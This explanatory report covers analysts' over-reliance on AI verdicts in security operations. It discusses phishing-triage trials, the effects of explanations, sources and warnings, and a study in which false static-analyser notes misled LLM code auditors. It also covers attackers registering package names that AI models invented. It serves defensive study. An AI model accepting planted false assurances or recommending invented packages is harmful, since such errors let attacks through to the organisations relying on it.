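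With the planted errors included, 88 per cent of the emails called malicious were malicious. At the trial's rate of one malicious email in five, analysts with AI found 3.1 times as many attacks per minute of work as the group without it.

The paper's abstract gives higher figures of up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and up to a 77 per cent improvement in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Both figures are for an agent that makes no mistakes. With the planted errors, the F1 score still improved by 48 per cent.

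Bono attributes about 83 per cent of the extra speed to skipping the cleared emails and 17 per cent to the verdicts and explanations. Analysts who reviewed all 25 emails with AI took about 50 minutes, compared with 57 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The aware group did divide its time differently. It spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 without AI, and 1.8 minutes on each harmless one, compared with 2.4. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match the totals only if they are minutes.)

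### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The group without AI never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have given that answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Same answer, with AI | Same answer, without AI | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.367 |
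| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the last row. Each analyst saw one wrongly cleared email, so about 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed the attack, compared with about nine of the 52 without AI. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the true increase between 12 and 46 percentage points.

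Bono writes in the abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". But they accepted "not malicious" verdicts much more readily than the evidence alone would have led them to. The AI caused more errors of omission, while the trial found no clear increase in errors of commission.

The trial was also too small to rule out substantial rubber-stamping of malicious verdicts. The same rough calculation gives a range from 13 points fewer wrongly confirmed alarms to 25 points more.

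The "not malicious" label seems to have made analysts more willing to call any email harmless. Their agreement with the label rose by 21 points when it was right, which prevented many false alarms, and by 29 points when it was wrong, which let attacks through.

Analysts had some reason to defer to the agent. In each set, one of the 20 emails it cleared was malicious. Analysts working without AI judged that email malicious 83 per cent of the time, but they also misjudged 35 per cent of the 19 harmless ones, or between six and seven. So only about one in nine of their suspicions about cleared emails was correct. Under the trial's scoring, an analyst who acted on such a suspicion would earn 0.44 points on average (4 × 0.11), compared with 0.89 for accepting the agent's verdict.

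The result still counts as over-reliance because analysts could have caught the error by checking the evidence. Most analysts without AI recognised the same attacks from that evidence. A real SOC also has different costs. By the same arithmetic, acting on the suspicion is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about eight times as much as a false alarm, and a successful phishing attack can easily cost more than that.

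### What this means for 1,000 attacks

Suppose a SOC receives 5,000 reported emails, of which 1,000 are malicious, the same proportion as in the trial. The agent flags 800 of the malicious emails (80 per cent) and clears the other 200. It also flags 200 harmless emails and clears the other 3,800.

If analysts review everything with the agent's help, they miss 96 of the 800 flagged attacks (12 per cent) and 92 of the 200 cleared attacks (46 per cent), for a total of 188.

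Without AI, they miss 18 per cent of the first 800 (144) and 17 per cent of the other 200 (34), for a total of 178.

If analysts review only what the agent flags, they again miss 96 of the 800 and never see the other 200, so they miss 296 in total. The same method gives the number of false alarms.

| Workflow | Emails reviewed | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5,000 | 178 | 1,426 |
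| AI, analysts review everything | 5,000 | 188 | 640 |
| AI, analysts review flagged emails only | 1,000 | 296 | 108 |

The difference between 178 and 188 is too small to mean much. When analysts reviewed everything, the AI made them better at confirming the attacks it flagged but worse at finding the ones it cleared, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The main benefit was that false alarms fell by more than half.

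Reviewing only the flagged emails cuts false alarms by over 90 per cent and the number of reviews by 80 per cent, but it misses 118 more attacks than working without AI. This example uses a recall of 82 per cent for the group without AI. With the paper's overall figure of 79 per cent, the difference would be about 86 attacks.

### The case for skipping cleared emails

Bono uses the over-reliance result to argue that analysts should not review any emails the agent has cleared. He reasons that analysts tend to agree with the agent about these emails, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

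The argument about time is strong. In the example, reviewing the 4,000 cleared emails would take about 120 hours, catch 108 attacks and produce 532 false alarms. That is a little over an hour of work for each attack caught. If only about 12 per cent of the emails were malicious, as in Microsoft's original sample, each attack would take about two hours to find because analysts would have to read more harmless emails.

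The argument about protection is weaker. Analysts caught 54 per cent of the wrongly cleared attacks, and skipping the review would mean missing them all. An hour or two of work may be worthwhile if it stops an attack that could give an intruder access to a hospital's network.

Bono concludes that the productivity gain comes without a loss of protection, but his recall figures do not establish this. With the planted errors, recall was 79 per cent without AI and 70 per cent when analysts saw only flagged emails. After he adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss shrank from nine points to four and was not statistically significant. Both estimates exceed the change of three points either way that the paper had suggested was acceptable. With a p-value of 0.497, the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8.

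The adjustment is hard to follow. Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, and they made up 20 per cent of the aware group, compared with 31 per cent of the group without AI. This imbalance should account for only about one point of the five-point difference, and the paper does not explain the rest.

Whether analysts can safely skip the emails the agent clears depends mostly on how many attacks the agent catches. If analysts still confirm 88 per cent of the attacks it flags, the agent has to catch about 90 to 93 per cent of all attacks for this workflow to miss no more than analysts without AI do. The workflow would miss more than they do if the agent caught 80 per cent, and fewer if it caught 99 per cent.

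An AI agent's design can greatly affect how many attacks it misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI systems that had to gather evidence about security alerts and decide which were real attacks. One design missed 40.4 per cent of the attacks, while another using the same model and alerts missed 3.1 per cent. The better design stated a conclusion, had it reviewed separately and required stronger evidence before closing an alert. Its developers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

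A SOC that never looks at cleared emails also has no good way to learn which kind of agent it has. The attacks the agent misses leave the queue along with the harmless emails, and the SOC finds out about a missed attack only if it causes visible damage. To measure recall, someone has to review a sample of the cleared emails or plant known attacks among them.

### How far the trial's results apply

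Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and already uses the workflow he recommends, and this is a reason to treat his conclusions with caution. However, his paper also contains the result most damaging to the product, which commercial interest is unlikely to explain.

The planted errors may differ from real ones. Bono put the false verdicts on attacks that the agent had recognised correctly and that most analysts without AI also recognised. A real agent is more likely to miss an unusually convincing email, which people may also struggle to identify. But a real explanation might contain an obvious mistake that alerts the analyst, whereas Bono made sure his borrowed explanations did not openly conflict with the email.

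The order of the emails could also have contributed to the misses. The aware group always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the first five emails, when analysts may have been less alert, while the group without AI could see it at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the labels, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the labels, but the paper does not report how often the blind group missed the wrongly cleared emails.

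Finally, the analysts had never used the agent before and judged only 25 emails. They might trust it more after months of mostly correct verdicts, or check its work more carefully after a memorable failure.

### Evidence from working SOCs

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked inside a university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The assistant gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report but could not change anything in the SOC's systems. In the last months of the project, six analysts used it on 108 real alerts.

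The assistant judged 38 alerts benign, 30 malicious and 40 uncertain. The paper's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts but downgraded eight of the 30 malicious ones. The AI also swayed analysts more in the phishing trial when it cleared an email than when it flagged one, although they still disagreed with it about some of the emails it cleared.

Nobody independently rechecked the alerts, so it is unknown whether the benign verdicts were all correct. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant, and the researchers gave access only to staff whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the risk of missed errors. The study therefore cannot show how many attacks both the assistant and the analysts missed.

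The analysts did correct the AI when they had information it lacked. They closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as benign. Fifteen of those 26 were about students opening connections to their own devices through a public service, which is ordinary at a university but looks suspicious on a company network.

The analysts also caught some clear mistakes. One alert mentioned a malware sample as background, but the assistant's draft treated it as if it had been found on the computer. The analyst closed the alert as benign. In another case, the assistant listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked as credible as the real ones, and the analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where it came from.

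Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. Their evidence supports this more strongly for cases where the assistant raised an alarm or made up details, which gave analysts something specific to question, than for cases where it reported no threat.

SOC staff know that a wrong all-clear is dangerous. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using LLMs. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few participants admitted that they did not always check what an LLM told them.

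One manager described how skipping reviews can become normal. People skip one because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the LLM is making more of the decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

Most participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. The phishing trial partly supports this preference, because the AI's false alarms did not clearly worsen analysts' judgement. But analysts confirmed 54 per cent of those false alarms, so a more cautious AI would still cause unnecessary work and disruption.

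### Experience and task difficulty

Participants in these interviews believed that less experienced analysts trust AI more, and some argued that only experts can reliably spot its mistakes. If that is right, junior staff, whom others expected to benefit most from LLMs, would also be the least able to use them safely.

Security research has not properly tested whether experience helps analysts notice the AI's errors. Bono found that the newest analysts identified more malicious emails overall, perhaps because junior staff do more of this work every day. He did not report whether they were better at catching the agent's errors. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions harmed experienced radiologists' accuracy less, but it still fell substantially.

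*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on beginners. In the study, 34 people judged phishing emails and 24 people, none of them professional analysts, judged records of network traffic. Participants judged half of the examples alone and half with an LLM.

The LLM helped more with the harder task, which was finding intrusions in network traffic. Participants found 59 per cent of them without the LLM and 75 per cent with it, even though the LLM on its own found only half. The share of phishing they caught rose from 91 to 94 per cent. Everyone did the traffic task without the LLM first, so practice could explain some of the improvement there.

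Wrong advice also seems to have been more persuasive in the traffic task, which was harder. Participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in five traffic cases and three phishing cases. The AI was wrong in about 13 per cent of 48 traffic sessions, or roughly six, so nearly all of its wrong answers in that task may have misled someone. These numbers are very small, and the two tasks used different models, so they are only weak evidence that task difficulty mattered.

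Participants ignored correct advice more often than they adopted wrong advice, in eight phishing cases and six traffic cases. They also changed a wrong answer to a right one in 14 cases per task. Making people more suspicious of the AI could therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Confident wording made participants more likely to follow the advice in the phishing task.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked without an LLM with 10 who could use one. Those with an LLM did better on most easy and medium tasks. For example, 88 per cent recognised a legitimate email as legitimate, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But on one hard question about choosing a defence, the LLM group gave inconsistent answers, and several students chose the wrong defence.

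The LLM also made the students' answers more alike. When the students matched four types of defence to four threats, everyone in the LLM group gave the same answer for two of the defences. Without an LLM, no more than about 55 per cent agreed on any answer. If a SOC asks a second analyst to check the first analyst's work, and both have consulted the same AI, their agreement may add little evidence that they are right.

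Pekaric and colleagues also report that students who recover well from stress benefited more from the LLM. They measured this ability with a questionnaire scored from 6 to 30. Scores in the LLM group had a standard deviation of only 0.88, so the result depends on differences of a point or two among ten people. Because the study did not plant any AI errors, it cannot show how often students would have caught one.

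Early experience with a tool may matter as well as job experience. Malamas and Koutras had people sort simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes deliberately misleading. Participants who saw errors early stayed sceptical even after the AI improved, while those who saw it succeed at first moved towards accepting almost everything.

This fits what practitioners describe, but the study is weak evidence. It reports no sample size or statistical tests, and some participants were not SOC analysts. Everyone reportedly saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people could have encountered errors earlier than others.

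*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that teams in a live security competition gave the AI larger parts of a problem as the event went on. This may have been sensible if the AI was doing well, and it does not show that the teams stopped checking its work.

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would address several of these gaps. Senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, and the researchers would vary the reasons, sources and confidence levels that the LLM gave.

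## What makes a reviewer check AI advice properly?

Many AI tools already show reasons, sources or a confidence level to encourage people to check the advice. Researchers have tested all three, as well as delaying the advice, warning people about errors and having a second AI do the review. One of the most common remedies made participants accept more wrong answers. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public.

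### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning. An analyst who sees only the word "malicious" has to investigate from scratch or trust the verdict. If the tool adds that the source address is on a list of known attackers, the analyst can check the list.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. An AI recommendation accompanied every alert, with one of these explanations:

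- a confidence display, such as a bar showing how certain the recommendation was
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which stated what would change the recommendation (for example, that the alert would get a lower priority if the source address were not on a threat list)
- a hybrid, which showed the confidence bar and revealed a rationale on request.

| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
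|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The hybrid did significantly better than the confidence display or the written rationale alone. Its lead over the counterfactual could be chance.

These results rank the four styles but do not show that any of them is better than a verdict alone, because nobody sorted alerts without an explanation. Rajhans also does not report how often people accepted wrong recommendations, so a style could have scored well just because it persuaded people to follow the AI when it was right. Each percentage rests on 96 decisions, so the gap between the best and worst styles is about 16 decisions.

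The hybrid also scored highest on what Rajhans calls trust calibration, with 77.9 out of 100 compared with 54.2 for the confidence display. But the score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score means people trusted the tool, which is good only if the tool was trustworthy. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

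According to Rajhans, novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured this effect in a larger experiment. They gave 308 American adults difficult two-choice questions with answers from an invented assistant called Theta, and varied whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

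| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time if it came without an explanation, but only 28 per cent of the time if it came with one.

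The figures for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

Explanations do not always have this effect. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the effort saved by relying on the AI. They had people look for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI and varied both. In some conditions, explanations reduced over-reliance. In *Trusting the Tool*'s summary, this happens when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

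This may help explain the phishing trial, in which analysts missed 46 per cent of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, even though its verdicts came with explanations. An analyst who is told that an email looks like a genuine Microsoft notice still has to do nearly all the checking. If the explanation named the website that the link opens, the analyst could compare that name with Microsoft's real one in seconds. Nobody has yet tested that change on analysts, and it would help only if they made the comparison.

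### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement when someone is making a decision, so that they have to think it through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. An AI tool can prompt the person for their own answer before showing the AI's, so that they don't start from the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 online workers. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

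Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Another version had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48 per cent in the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with immediate advice, 27 per cent with forcing and 49 per cent without any AI. Forcing therefore prevented slightly less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

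Forcing did not improve results overall. Participants identified the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. People rejected more bad advice but seem to have made less use of good advice. This trade-off could still suit a SOC if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

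The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Both take time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 flagged emails would add more than eight hours of work, unless analysts used the wait to examine the email.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but not more mentally demanding. With these designs, only people who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at choosing the ideal replacement when the AI was wrong, although both they and the other participants became better at spotting the problem ingredient.

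Newer experiments with LLMs are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After reading the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if an important step changed or failed, some answered both sets, and the rest got no questions.

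Ghosh and colleagues report that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. However, the group that got these questions did significantly better only than the group that got the what-if questions, and neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the main result. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were 55 per cent lower with the assumption questions than with no questions. The paper does not resolve the conflict, so the experiment is poor evidence that such questions help. The experiment also did not test whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's draft, because everyone saw the draft before the questions.

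Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people handle mistakes by chatbots and similar assistants. They describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities with an LLM's help. In one version, the advice only implied an answer, so readers had to work it out. This reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to follow the advice.

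### Sources and visible contradictions

Unlike explanations, links to sources let the reader look outside the AI's answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by six.

Most assistants explain their answers by default, so the more realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 83 to 77 per cent, barely below the 78 per cent for wrong answers given without an explanation or sources.

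Participants clicked a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases where they had one. The links also made them more confident in their final answer, even when Theta was wrong. Some wrote that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible, which is a poor reason to trust it because citations can be fabricated.

When a bare answer came with sources, participants spent about 11 seconds longer on questions Theta got right and 30 seconds longer on those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants found a conflict between the answer and the source and took time to resolve it.

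The links in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate. Security teams cannot assume this of the links they receive, which may lead to the vendor's own website or to a planted page.

Contradictions within an answer can also warn reviewers that it is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One placed more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation.

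The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. The answers were also short and needed no special knowledge. A contradiction between two log entries in a long incident report would be harder to notice. Many wrong answers also contain no contradiction.

### Confidence signals

A confidence score could help analysts spend their time on the least certain answers, but the recent models Qian tested were overconfident. In Rajhans' study, participants made the fewest correct decisions with the confidence display, and 42 per cent said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details.

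Even an accurate score does not tell an analyst what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose calculating a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being a real attack. Closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when:

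*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. An alert marked "30 per cent likely to be malicious" therefore needs investigating, though an analyst might close it because it is probably harmless. The low threshold creates extra work, since about ten in 11 alerts right at the threshold would be harmless.

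Chowdhury and Tanvir report that a poorly designed confidence display increases the number of missed attacks, but they tested this only in a simulation with two conventional classifiers and a public dataset of network records. They assumed that analysts who trust the display too much would escalate an alert only at 70 per cent confidence or above, instead of the usual 50. Raising the threshold can only add missed attacks, so the result follows from the assumption and does not show how real analysts behave.

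Some evidence suggests that better wording helps. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of LLM explanations to the model's internal confidence. This made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but it does not help when the internal confidence is wrong.

### Why doubt alone does not protect

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often combine. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. They also distinguish attempting verification from succeeding at it.

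The hospital analyst from the earlier example could fail at any of these points. The analyst might suspect that the package is fake but install it anyway because the intruder is still active. Or the analyst might look up the package and see that the name exists, but not notice that an unknown publisher released it three weeks ago. Even an analyst who notices this might decide that the risk is acceptable.

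More doubt may achieve little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 analysts receive the same wrong recommendation and 80 doubt it. Half of the doubters, 40 analysts, check it. Of those, 28 find the error and 25 reject the advice.

If a warning made all 100 analysts doubt the recommendation and nothing else changed, about 31 would reject it. If instead the original 80 doubters all checked it, 50 would reject it. The example leaves out analysts who reject advice without checking it, but they would reject good recommendations too.

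General warnings mostly affect how much people doubt AI, and the evidence that they work is weak. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In an experiment, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also followed an aid they knew could fail.

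Liu and colleagues, also cited in the review, show more directly that people can doubt AI advice without checking it. They recorded 77 people using an LLM that sometimes gave plausible false information. Those who over-relied most often skipped reading the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. They also accepted some of the false information after hesitating over it.

Specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect more errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A SOC might similarly warn analysts that the assistant often confuses vulnerabilities from the current campaign with those from older ones, so that they know which passage to open. Somebody has to measure the assistant's errors to write such a warning, and update the warning when the model changes.

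### A second AI as reviewer

An organisation could also ask another AI to review the advice. This saves human time, but the second AI may accept its input as readily as a person would. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with LLMs that audited C and C++ code for vulnerabilities. Each model received a function and notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

Some of the notes were false. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either by reading the code. The researchers compared the results with those from true notes about the same operations.

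False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities with true notes and 64 per cent with false assurances. With false alarms, it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions, 79 per cent instead of 67. In a later test of seven more models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations tested.

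The likely reason is that a false alarm prompts a search for the missing check, while a false assurance suggests there is nothing to look for. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers but false assurances in only 28 per cent. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error but often did not look for it unless asked. In the phishing trial, false assurances also swayed people more easily than false alarms did.

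Most attempts to make the models more careful failed:

- **Instructions.** Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 per cent in the first test. On new code, detection rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could be chance.
- **Showing the evidence.** Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help, even though the line contradicted the false ones.
- **Removing assurances.** This did not help against false notes, and it lowered detection by ten points when the notes were true.
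- **Deciding first.** Having the model audit the code before it saw the notes made true notes somewhat more useful but did little against false assurances.

The most successful remedy was to check the claims in a separate step. The researchers first asked the model to compare each claim with the code. In a second request, they asked for the audit and included a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On code they had not used before, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54 to 66 per cent when the notes contained false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true.

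For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78 to 84 per cent, which could be due to chance. The method also doubles the number of requests. In earlier tests, showing the contradicted claims worked better than withholding them, so a reviewer seems to benefit from knowing that a claim failed.

The separate check worked because the model could compare the claims with the code. An AI reviewing the hospital's log package would similarly need the registry record, the source code and a sample of the logs. If it read only the first assistant's answer, or the same promotional page, its approval would not be an independent check. Some claims cannot be settled this way. For example, the code cannot show whether a vendor passed a laboratory test, so someone has to get the result from the laboratory.

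*Trusting the Tool* did not test whether people made better decisions after reading an AI reviewer's report. If a report says the advice has been verified, people might not check the report either.

### Evidence and cost compared

| Intervention | Best evidence | Security professionals tested? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Kim and colleagues: agreement with wrong answers rose from 78% to 83%. Rajhans: accuracy ranged from 65% to 82% between styles | 12 analysts, with no comparison to a bare verdict | 17 to 21 seconds per alert in total; counterfactuals took the most effort |
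| Deciding first, requesting advice or waiting for it | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64%, with no overall gain | No | An initial judgement or a 30-second wait, and less use of correct advice |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Ghosh and colleagues: no reliable improvement over asking nothing | No | Extra questions for each task |
| Links to sources | Kim and colleagues: agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, or from 83% to 77% with an explanation | No | About 11 to 30 seconds per question without an explanation |
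| Confidence display | Rajhans: lowest accuracy of four styles, at 65% | 12 analysts, with no comparison to a bare verdict | Little effort to read, but the scores need calibration |
| General warning | Trial by Kıyak and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues: no change in the use of advice | No, medical students | Almost none |
| Description of where the AI fails | Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues: better error detection in three kinds of task | No | Measuring the AI's errors and keeping the description current |
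| Separate check by an AI | *Trusting the Tool*: detection rose from 54% to 66% for one model, with no significant gain for another | No human reviewers | Twice as many requests to the model |

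## What should be checked before a recommended tool is installed or bought?

A useful check would give a different result if the AI were wrong. Finding a package's name in a registry often fails this test, as does asking a second chatbot. Better checks each catch only some failures, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones that rule out fakes and end with the slow ones that measure quality.

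### Why a registered name proves nothing

Once an attacker registers a package name that an AI invented, the registry shows an ordinary page with a description, a version number and a working installation command. Looking up the name then appears to confirm the AI's advice instead of exposing its mistake.

*Names Can Hurt*, a 2026 study by Raj and Sahu, measured this with lookalike packages. They gave 300 programming requests to a small Llama model and passed its failures to a larger one. Their software looked up each package on PyPI, then evaluated the registry details of those that existed. About half of the recommendations it flagged as suspicious, 90 in all, had passed the lookup.

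That figure of one half is probably too high. Six names account for 54 of the 90 flags, and all six are correct in code but wrong in an installation command. One of them, "pil", is the name used in code for the image package Pillow, and it drew 36 flags. The software read both code and installation commands, and the paper does not separate the two, so many of these flags may be for correct code.

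The danger doesn't depend on the exact share. Anyone who sees "PIL" in a program and types it into an installation command gets whatever package has that name. The 25 invented names in Churilov's study that people later registered would also pass a lookup today. So would 13 npm names that the models he tested suggested, although these lead only to placeholders that npm put up after removing malware.

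Registries block some but not all invented names. When Churilov disclosed an earlier version of his shared list, PyPI's security team told him that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open to registration.

### Why a sales representative or a second chatbot is not enough

Most buyers in Gartner's survey preferred to check AI output with sales staff, but a buyer learns little from a sales representative's recommendation. Even an honest representative who knows the product well would probably recommend it whether or not it was the best choice, because they earn money by selling it. The representative can still help by naming the auditor or laboratory behind a claim, which the buyer can then contact directly.

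A second chatbot that reads the same promotional pages will tend to reach the same conclusion. Models also share mistakes when they haven't read any pages. In *Names Can Hurt*, the larger Llama model was given 85 requests that the smaller one had failed to answer without suggesting a suspicious package. It failed on 71 of them too, often with the same invented names. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, since many of these requests were written to provoke invented names and correct code could count as a failure for both models.

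Raj and Sahu suggest checking with a second model from a different company, but they did not test this. Churilov's results suggest it would help only partly. For each pair of his models, he pooled the distinct package names that either had invented. On average, both models had invented 22 per cent of these names. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 34 per cent. If a second model disagrees with the first, there is good reason to investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that a package is genuine.

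### Checking software before installing it

The checks below run from the quickest to the slowest. A failure at any step is a reason to stop.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the publisher's site by a route the AI did not supply | Invented addresses and fake download sites | A real publisher with a bad product |
| Match the exact name, publisher and history | Invented names, lookalikes and newly planted packages | A genuine package that an attacker has taken over |
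| Verify the signature or hash | A file that someone altered or replaced | Harmful code that the publisher released |
| Inspect the dependencies | Components with known flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Run the software in isolation | Visible harmful behaviour and poor performance | Malware that waits before it acts |

The hospital analyst who needs a log utility could start with the official documentation of the web server that wrote the logs, since its developers may list tools for reading them. For commercial software, an address in an existing contract is a good starting point. A web search is less reliable, because the fake utility sites found by Microsoft ranked highly in ordinary search results. Adverts are even less reliable than search results.

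The analyst copies the installation name from the publisher's documentation and compares it with the AI's version character by character. The analyst then checks the registry page for who published the package, when it first appeared and where its source code is. The source code project's page also has to name the package, because anyone can link their own package to a famous GitHub project.

The date of a package's first release can help reveal an invented name. If an assistant recommends a package without searching the web, and the package first appeared after the model's training ended, the model cannot have learned about it, so the name is an invention or a coincidence. A recent date is weaker evidence against a package that the analyst found by another route, because genuine software can also be new. The date can also mislead, because PyPI shows only the earliest upload that still exists,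 and the publisher may have deleted older files.

The analyst should also search OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, for the package's name. A clean result means only that nobody has reported the package.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. If the download's SHA-256 hash (a widely used kind) matches the one the publisher lists, the download is almost certainly the file the publisher intended. But a matching hash on a fake site doesn't show that the file is genuine, because whoever made the fake file can list its hash too.

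A digital signature is stronger because the publisher creates it with a secret key that an attacker should not have. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, as long as they got that key from a trustworthy source. A valid signature from an unknown publisher shows only that this publisher signed the file.

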